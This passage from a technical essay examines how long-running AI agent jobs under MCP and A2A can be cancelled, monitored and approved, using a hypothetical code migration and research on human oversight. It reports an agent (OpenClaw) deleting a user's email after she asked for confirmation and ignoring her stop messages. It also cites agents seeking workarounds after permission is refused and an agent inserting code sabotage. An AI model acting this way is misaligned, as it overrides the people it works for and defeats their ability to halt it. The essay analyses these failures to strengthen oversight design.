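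    "createdAt": "2026-09-08T14:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-09-08T15:02:10Z",
    "ttlMs": 86400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 60000
  }
}
```

The server has to put the list of changes in `statusMessage` because a cancelled task has no `result` field. If a program has to repair `payments`, the server also needs an ordinary tool that returns each repository's state as structured data.

### Work on other servers

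The performance test runs as a task on the test server, with the migration server as the client. Cancelling the migration doesn't cancel the test. MCP's task record has no field for a parent or child task, and `tasks/cancel` applies to a single ID. The developer's host can't cancel the test either, because only the migration server has the test's task ID and permission to use it.

The migration server therefore has to pass the cancellation on. The order matters, since a tool that cancelled the existing subtasks first could start another one a moment later:

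1. Stop starting new subtasks.
2. Send a cancel request for each running subtask.
3. Poll each one until it reaches a final status.
4. Mark the migration `cancelled`, and name any subtask that did not stop.

This works only if the migration server saved the test's task ID where it can still find it. If the server crashed and lost the ID, the test would keep running and no one could cancel it through MCP. Like the migration server, the test server is also allowed to acknowledge a cancel request and carry on.

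If the migration server had run the test as an open HTTP call, the connection would have broken when the migration process exited, and the test server would have treated that as a cancellation. A broken connection doesn't cancel a task, so the migration continues when the laptop closes, but the test can also keep running after the migration process exits.

In A2A, related tasks can share a `contextId`, so a client can list the tasks in one context and cancel each of them. But the list covers only the tasks that one agent holds and the client is allowed to see. If that agent has delegated work to an agent at another company, the client again depends on the first agent to pass on the cancel request.

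Clients can also have trouble sending a valid cancel request. *Cancel Agent Task*, a page in the documentation for the Agno agent framework, warns that the generated description of its A2A interface omits the request body, although the server rejects an empty one. Google Cloud's *Method* reference for cancelling A2A tasks instead requires an empty body. It also says that the client should expect no more updates after a supported cancellation, so a lack of updates isn't evidence that the remote work has ended.

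Some servers set a deadline for work to stop after a cancel request. In the A2A toolkit from Coding Crashkurse, a worker can check whether its task has been cancelled and exit cleanly, but if it takes too long, the toolkit forcibly cancels the task. A deadline is useful for a test run, which changes nothing important. For the table changes in `payments`, the deadline would have to be long enough for the worker to finish or reverse a change.

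### When the job finishes first

A job may finish before a cancel request reaches the server. Suppose the developer presses stop just as the server completes the sixth and last repository. With an ordinary call, the client should ignore any result that arrives after it sends the cancel request, so the developer could believe the migration had stopped early when every repository had changed.

Under the November 2025 task rules, the server had to reject a cancel request for a finished task with error `-32602`. It had to use the same code for a task ID that didn't exist, so developers could tell the two cases apart only by the message text. The July 2026 extension lists no error for a finished task, and the server can send the same empty acknowledgement as for a running one. If the client still had the ID, its next `tasks/get` would then return `completed` and the full result.

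### Undoing the changes

Even after a clean stop, two of the six repositories use the new runtime, three still use the old one, and `payments` uses a mix of both. If `payments` depends on a library in `accounts`, it might not work with either version of the library. The developer has to decide whether to finish the changes to `payments`, undo them, or undo the changes in all the repositories.

MCP has no request that reverses a tool call, so the server's developers have to provide compensating actions, operations that counteract steps already taken. For `accounts` and `catalogue`, the server could add commits that reverse the changes. For `payments`, it could convert the two tables back to their old format, but only if the original conversion didn't discard data. The server should normally undo the steps in reverse order, so that it restores the tables before it restores the code that needs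 them.

Compensating actions should begin only after the work has stopped. If one restores a table while the old worker is still running, the worker may change the table again. Compensation can also fail halfway, so the server should record each step and make it safe to repeat.

Unfinished work is much easier to undo if the tool prepares for it. If the migration tool makes all its changes on a separate branch and doesn't change the tables until the end, undoing an unfinished migration means deleting the branch. Some effects, such as a delivered email, can't be reversed.

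### The agent that deleted its owner's email

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reported her post saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but its summary is AI-generated. The account of the failed stop comes from Yue and is supported by a screenshot of the conversation.

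According to the description of the screenshot on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, Yue sent four messages in about three minutes:

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

Meanwhile, the agent was running commands to find and delete messages. It labelled one command a "nuclear option" that would delete everything older than 15 February except what was on a list to keep.

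In a test version numbered 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases that stop a run when a user sends them alone, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The current list in the OpenClaw documentation also includes "stop don't do anything", so the last three of Yue's messages would all work today. The release notes don't mention her case, but their timing and wording suggest that her messages didn't work because the older version treated at least some of them as ordinary chat.

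A cancel request sent as an ordinary message may come too late to stop the work. The June 2026 OpenClaw documentation describes a mode that shows new messages to the model during a run. Tools that are already running finish first, and the model then sees the message before its next decision. In other modes, the message waits until the run has ended, and the agent might have emptied the inbox by then. The software may have behaved differently in February.

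The model's context was probably a separate problem. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suspected her main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. If the resulting summary left out her instruction to confirm, the model would have continued without it. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but she wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

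The evidence therefore points to faults in the model and the host, not in a protocol. The model acted without the confirmation Yue had asked for, and the host apparently failed to recognise her commands to stop. The host also kept the confirmation rule only in the model's context. If the host's code had required her approval before each deletion, compaction could not have removed the rule.

The agent was deleting her email through a series of short commands. Even a perfect `tasks/cancel` would not have saved it, because the model could have issued the next command after one was cancelled. The host had to stop the loop that runs the model. Stopping that loop is not enough for the migration, because the remote server would keep rewriting repositories after the agent stopped. A stop button has to end the model's loop, cancel every open call and task, and then show which of them have stopped.

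OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases helps but is still unreliable, because a phrase works only when it is the whole message. "Stop, you're deleting everything" may still reach the model as ordinary chat. A button that the host handles directly doesn't depend on the user's wording.

### What the law and Microsoft's draft code require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to intervene or to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

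A tool that migrates a company's code would not normally be high-risk. If a system is high-risk, acknowledging a cancel request would not be enough, because Article 14 requires the system to halt. The words "safe state" allow a server to finish changing a database table before it stops, but don't require it to reverse the changes it has already made.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires Microsoft's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

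A model that followed the draft code would not resist when the developer pressed stop, but its compliance would not affect a migration already running on another company's server. Article 14 comes closer to covering this case because it applies to the whole high-risk system. A provider whose system depends on outside MCP servers can't cite the protocol as proof that the system halts, because the 2026 rules let each server continue after a cancel request. The provider would have to test what each server does after acknowledging the request, or get a contractual commitment from the company that runs it.

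## Whether people can see and supervise what is running

The server's task record holds only part of what a supervisor needs to know about the migration. Few people can access the record, and the host controls how much of it is displayed.

### What a task record leaves out

Under the July 2026 extension, a supervisor has little information beyond a task's status and the server's optional `statusMessage`. Model Context Protocol lists "progress visibility" as one advantage of tasks over an open call, and shared statuses do help, because they let a host sort jobs from any server into running, waiting for an answer and finished.

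But the migration spends nearly all of its three hours in `working`, and that status answers few of a supervisor's questions:

| Question | What the task record shows |
|---|---|
| Does the server need an answer from someone? | `input_required`, with the question |
| Is the job queued, running or stuck? | `working` in all three cases |
| What has it changed so far, and has anything failed? | Only what the server writes in `statusMessage` |
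| Who started it, and with which tool? | Nothing |
| Has someone already asked it to stop? | Nothing, until it stops |

The server can't fill these gaps with other messages, because Chang and McCaffrey rule out both progress notifications and log notifications (lines of diagnostic text for the client) on tasks. A running task also has no field for partial results. If the migration runs as a task instead of an open call, it can continue after the developer closes their laptop, but the developer may see less detail about it.

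The `lastUpdatedAt` time may not reveal a stall, because the rules don't set how often a server must refresh it. In Chang and McCaffrey's worked example, it keeps the same value from the task's creation to its completion. If a server changes it only when the status changes, a process that has been hung for 40 minutes looks the same as one that is still working.

A server can send a much more informative message. "Rewriting payments: 60 of 120 files, last file finished 14:52" gives the repository, the count and a time that stops advancing if the worker hangs. But this is still the server's own account, and people tend to believe such accounts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes people using an agent that orders food and looks things up on the web. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to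 the basket and believed it, although the basket in the browser held only two. A migration server should therefore also link to something the developer can check independently, such as the branch or the test report.

### Why clients can no longer list tasks

The 2026 redesign removed `tasks/list` because a server often can't determine which tasks belong to the caller. A server without logins can look up a task ID when a client presents it, but it can't determine whether two IDs belong to the same person. With sessions, the server could have listed only the tasks from the current session. But the protocol no longer had sessions, and Chang and McCaffrey found no other way for a server to separate callers' tasks by itself.

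Leaving out `tasks/list` protects privacy. If a server without logins answered it, every caller would get the IDs of everyone's tasks and could control any task whose ID works as a password. Even a list of status messages could reveal, for example, that a company is changing its payment system. Omitting the method prevents this mistake, which the small teams behind many MCP servers might not notice.

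People with a good reason to check on running tasks need a task ID that may exist only on the sleeping laptop. Without it, the developer can't open the host on a phone and ask the server what is still running, and the colleague can't ask which task is changing `accounts`. An administrator who wants to pause all agent jobs before a database upgrade can't get a list of them through MCP and has to rely on the server's own dashboard, if there is one.

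The privacy argument doesn't justify removing the method for listing tasks from every server. The method was already optional, and a server that requires users to log in can safely show each user their own tasks. If the server makes the required access checks by user account, it already has the information needed to list them. Chang and McCaffrey could have kept the method for such servers alone, at the risk that a careless developer would enable it elsewhere. An ordinary tool that lists the caller's jobs is a weaker substitute, because no host will be programmed to look for it.

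### Lists in A2A and records in the host

A2A has a standard request for listing tasks. In Google Cloud's version, a client can filter the list by conversation, by status and by the time of the last status change. The developer's phone could request every task that is waiting for an answer and has changed status since 14:00:

```http
GET /tasks?status=TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED&statusTimestampAfter=2026-09-08T14:00:00Z HTTP/1.1
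Host: migrations.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <developer's access token>
A2A-Version: 1.0
```

This works from any device because the token identifies the developer. Google Cloud requires authorisation for the call, which avoids the problem that led MCP to drop its list. Whether the colleague can see the migration depends on the permissions the agent's operator has set.

A developer with jobs on five servers would need five such lists, and some of the servers may not offer one. The host can list all the jobs because it received every task ID and also has the tool name, arguments and conversation for each call. If it saves this record to the user's account instead of the laptop, the phone can show all the jobs and poll them. The record still contains only the jobs that this host started, so a security team that wants to see everyone's jobs needs lists from the servers or the logs of a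 shared gateway.

### Libraries that hide the task

A host that supports tasks may still show users nothing about them. If a library polls internally and returns only the final result, as FastMCP's client does and as Chang and McCaffrey suggest, the application just has a function call that takes three hours to return. Unless the library also passes on each status change, the application never receives the message about `payments` and can show only a spinner.

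Libraries may expose the whole lifecycle, and hosts may show `statusMessage` to the user or the model, but neither has to. The November 2025 revision also left this open and, in the words of Model Context Protocol, "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". This flexibility suits a protocol that serves both phone apps and unattended scripts, but two developers using the same migration server may see very different amounts of what it is doing.

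### What hosts show

Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen in Claude Code that lists all of a user's background sessions across projects. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents it as replacing a row of terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to do next. Sessions that need the user appear near the top. Each icon's colour shows whether the session is working, waiting, idle, completed, failed or stopped, and the icon's shape shows whether the session's process is still running.

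Each row also has a one-line summary. While a session works, Claude Code refreshes the summary from the session's output at most once every 15 seconds. During a long turn, a small model also rewrites it every few minutes. Selecting a waiting session shows its exact question and how long it has been waiting. If the session has opened a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the row links to it and colours the link by the state of the pull request's checks. This gives the user some evidence besides the agent's description.

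The rows represent conversations, though, not jobs on servers. A question from an MCP server puts the session under "Needs input", so the developer would notice the `payments` request. But "Working" means only that Claude is running tools or writing, so a session waiting on a hung migration can look the same as one waiting on a healthy one. Subagents don't get their own rows. Claude Code sends its alerts through the terminal while the screen is open, which doesn't help a developer who has gone home. The feature is still a research preview.

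*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the choices behind Crewroom, a desktop host that Joshi built. If the model's provider sends nothing for 20 seconds, Crewroom shows what it is waiting for, how long it has waited and when it will reconnect. This is more useful than a spinner, but these details can be wrong. When Joshi simulated an overloaded provider, Crewroom gave up five to six minutes before the time it had displayed. It made 18 requests but never showed more than "try 2 of 10". In another test, it reported that a command had timed out while the command was still running.

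Joshi tested only Crewroom this way, so other hosts may have the same faults or different ones. One of Joshi's rules is that every number on the screen should come from the record that controls the program's behaviour. Following it would prevent some of these faults. For a task, the host should show the time of its last successful poll next to the status. If a developer sees "Working, checked at 14:52" at 17:00, they know the status may be out of date.

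### How closely people watch

The largest body of usage data comes from one company, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
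| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20%, users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, more experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87%, simplest tasks | 67%, complex tasks |

Anthropic's explanation for the second and third rows is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can supervise an agent well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Consistent with this, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Most mistakes may also be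 recoverable, since only 0.8% of tool calls on the public interface appeared irreversible.

The interruption rate is weaker evidence of close attention than it seems. It counts interruptions per turn, and an experienced user's turns may contain more work and so more reasons to step in. It also doesn't measure how many problems people missed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users made 17% of them because they thought Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Those users may have been right, or they may have stopped work that was going well because they couldn't tell that it was.

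The data provide little evidence about jobs like the migration, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in a thousand ran as long as 45 minutes. All the figures come from Anthropic's products, and Claude itself did much of the classification, including the estimate of irreversible actions. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports average Claude Code use of 20 hours a week, so any weakness in supervision now affects a large part of users' working time.

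Other evidence suggests that organisations supervise agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A team that chooses an agent by its accuracy alone may therefore need more human review than it planned for.

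### Do better displays help?

People who run several agents at once often don't notice when one needs their attention. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 14 experienced developers described how they work. Most ran two to four sessions at a time. They watched for the Claude logo to stop moving or GitHub Copilot's dot to stop blinking, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question. They most often missed requests for clarification and errors.

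People can't supervise a coding agent by reading everything it writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. If an agent wrote without pause for three hours, reading its output would take between 19 and 26 hours.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, session logs and a dashboard that highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. With the tool, they completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2. Their rating of their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, which could easily be chance.

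The participants all worked at one company, most were new to running agents in parallel, and they didn't have to review the code. They tested the whole tool at once, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the dashboard. The experiment supports the narrow but useful conclusion that a good overview helps people notice which agent to look at but doesn't make them feel more able to correct it.

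Noticing that a job has finished is also easier than noticing that it went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily spotted defects that made the checks fail, but often missed those that passed, while feeling confident. Many had run only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers outside the laboratory treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct.

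This finding matters for MCP because, under the 2026 rules, a task ends as `completed` even if its tool reported an error. If a host shows every completed task in green, it hides the kind of failure that, when visible, made people look more closely. The host should check the result for an error before choosing the colour.

More explanation doesn't reliably help people find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a research interface that shows an agent's plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that finished properly, 16 had a wrong result. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, especially after looking away.

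Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, because a sensible-looking process reassured them about a wrong answer. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions worked best, so the researchers built the final version around it. People found errors faster with that version, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than before. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had 12 people, but the rise in confidence matters for anyone designing a status screen. For the migration, "6 repositories requested, 5 pass their tests, `search` has 2 failures" is probably a better summary than a diagram of the steps.

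None of these experiments included a job that ran for hours while the person did something else, which is the case tasks are meant for. Coming back to a job after a long absence is probably harder. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants said, after missing the right moment, "it's hard for me to go back".

### Approvals that wait while the user is away

When the server pauses to ask about the `payments` tables, the task record includes the question but not how long the server will wait or what it will do without an answer. The TTL limits how long the record lasts, and the server and the host determine the rest.

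Joshi tried ten other agent programs and could see how five of them handle an unanswered approval request. Four of the five waited indefinitely. This count is only a rough guide, because Joshi's notes don't record versions or dates. Waiting is the safe choice for a database change, because nobody has approved it. But it can delay the work by a whole night, and the display may not show why. Joshi lists cases in which a screen shows "Nothing running" while a chat is waiting for approval.

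The host could also deny the request after a timeout. The migration could then skip `payments` and finish the other repositories, if the tool can handle that. But the server or the model may treat the denial as the developer's decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to proceed after a person refuses permission. Joshi therefore wants each refusal to include its source, so that a timeout is never mistaken for the developer's refusal. The same confusion can arise without a timeout, if the host answers "cancel" to its open requests when it shuts down.

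For scheduled jobs that start with nobody present, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that would need approval. The owner then has to decide in advance what the job may do, which takes more work but avoids leaving approval requests unanswered.

Other designs let the agent keep working while a request awaits approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a tool that needs approval saves the exact request and gives the agent an ID for the pending decision. The saved request runs unchanged once someone approves it. It goes to the approvers named in the tool's policy, so a database administrator could answer while the developer is on the train. Under MCP's rules, the question goes to whichever client polls the task, and the host would have to forward it to anyone else.

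A migration server could also continue with `search` while it waits for an answer about `payments`. But the server can include a question only while the status is `input_required`, so the task would appear paused while the server was still changing files. The server should explain in `statusMessage` that other work is continuing.

Approval requests can also reach the user on another device. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent system that sends each request to the user's Telegram chat with buttons to approve or deny it. Every request has its own ID, so an answer can't go to the wrong job, and the session stays alive while the request is open. The drawback is that a person can approve a database change with one tap on a small screen. Joshi would let people approve routine requests from a notification but require them to open the full request if the host has marked it as dangerous. On a locked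 phone, the notification can offer only the option to deny.

### When more prompts mean less attention

One alert about `payments` can be useful, but a developer asked to approve every change would soon stop reading the requests. There could be 120 for the `payments` repository alone, one for each file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but no longer pay close attention to the requests.

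*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, a prompt had appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Some incidents involved both problems. These cases show that a prompt is weak protection if people can't understand it or have turned it off, but because the collection contains only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

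Adding information to each prompt doesn't necessarily solve this. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave up on reviewing the details because there were too many or they had too little time. The paper also warns that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure, so a host shouldn't take it to mean that the user wants fewer questions. Explicit warnings also have limits. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

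The form of the request probably matters more than the number of words. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that people get the most useful information when they approve a plan or a set of file changes. Most products instead ask people to approve single commands, each shown as one line of code. The migration server's question about three named database tables is closer to the better design, since the developer can understand the effect and decides only once. It is still unclear how carefully people read even good requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have studied code review and permission prompts separately, and don't know whether a developer who is careful with one is careful with the other.

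Job status alerts are less tiring than permission prompts because there are fewer of them. The migration needs one alert when the server asks about `payments` and another when the job ends. In Long and colleagues' experiment, alerts like these were associated with better awareness and less effort, but 20 minutes is too short to show whether people start to ignore them.

Those two alerts would still miss a migration that hangs, because nothing changes to trigger a message. The experienced developers in Long and colleagues' interviews relied on their own sense of time, and went to look if a deployment that normally took two or three minutes was still running after ten. A host could similarly alert the developer when `statusMessage` hasn't changed for 20 minutes. But some test suites run longer than that without a fault, and the task record has a field for how often to poll but none for how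 long the current step should take.
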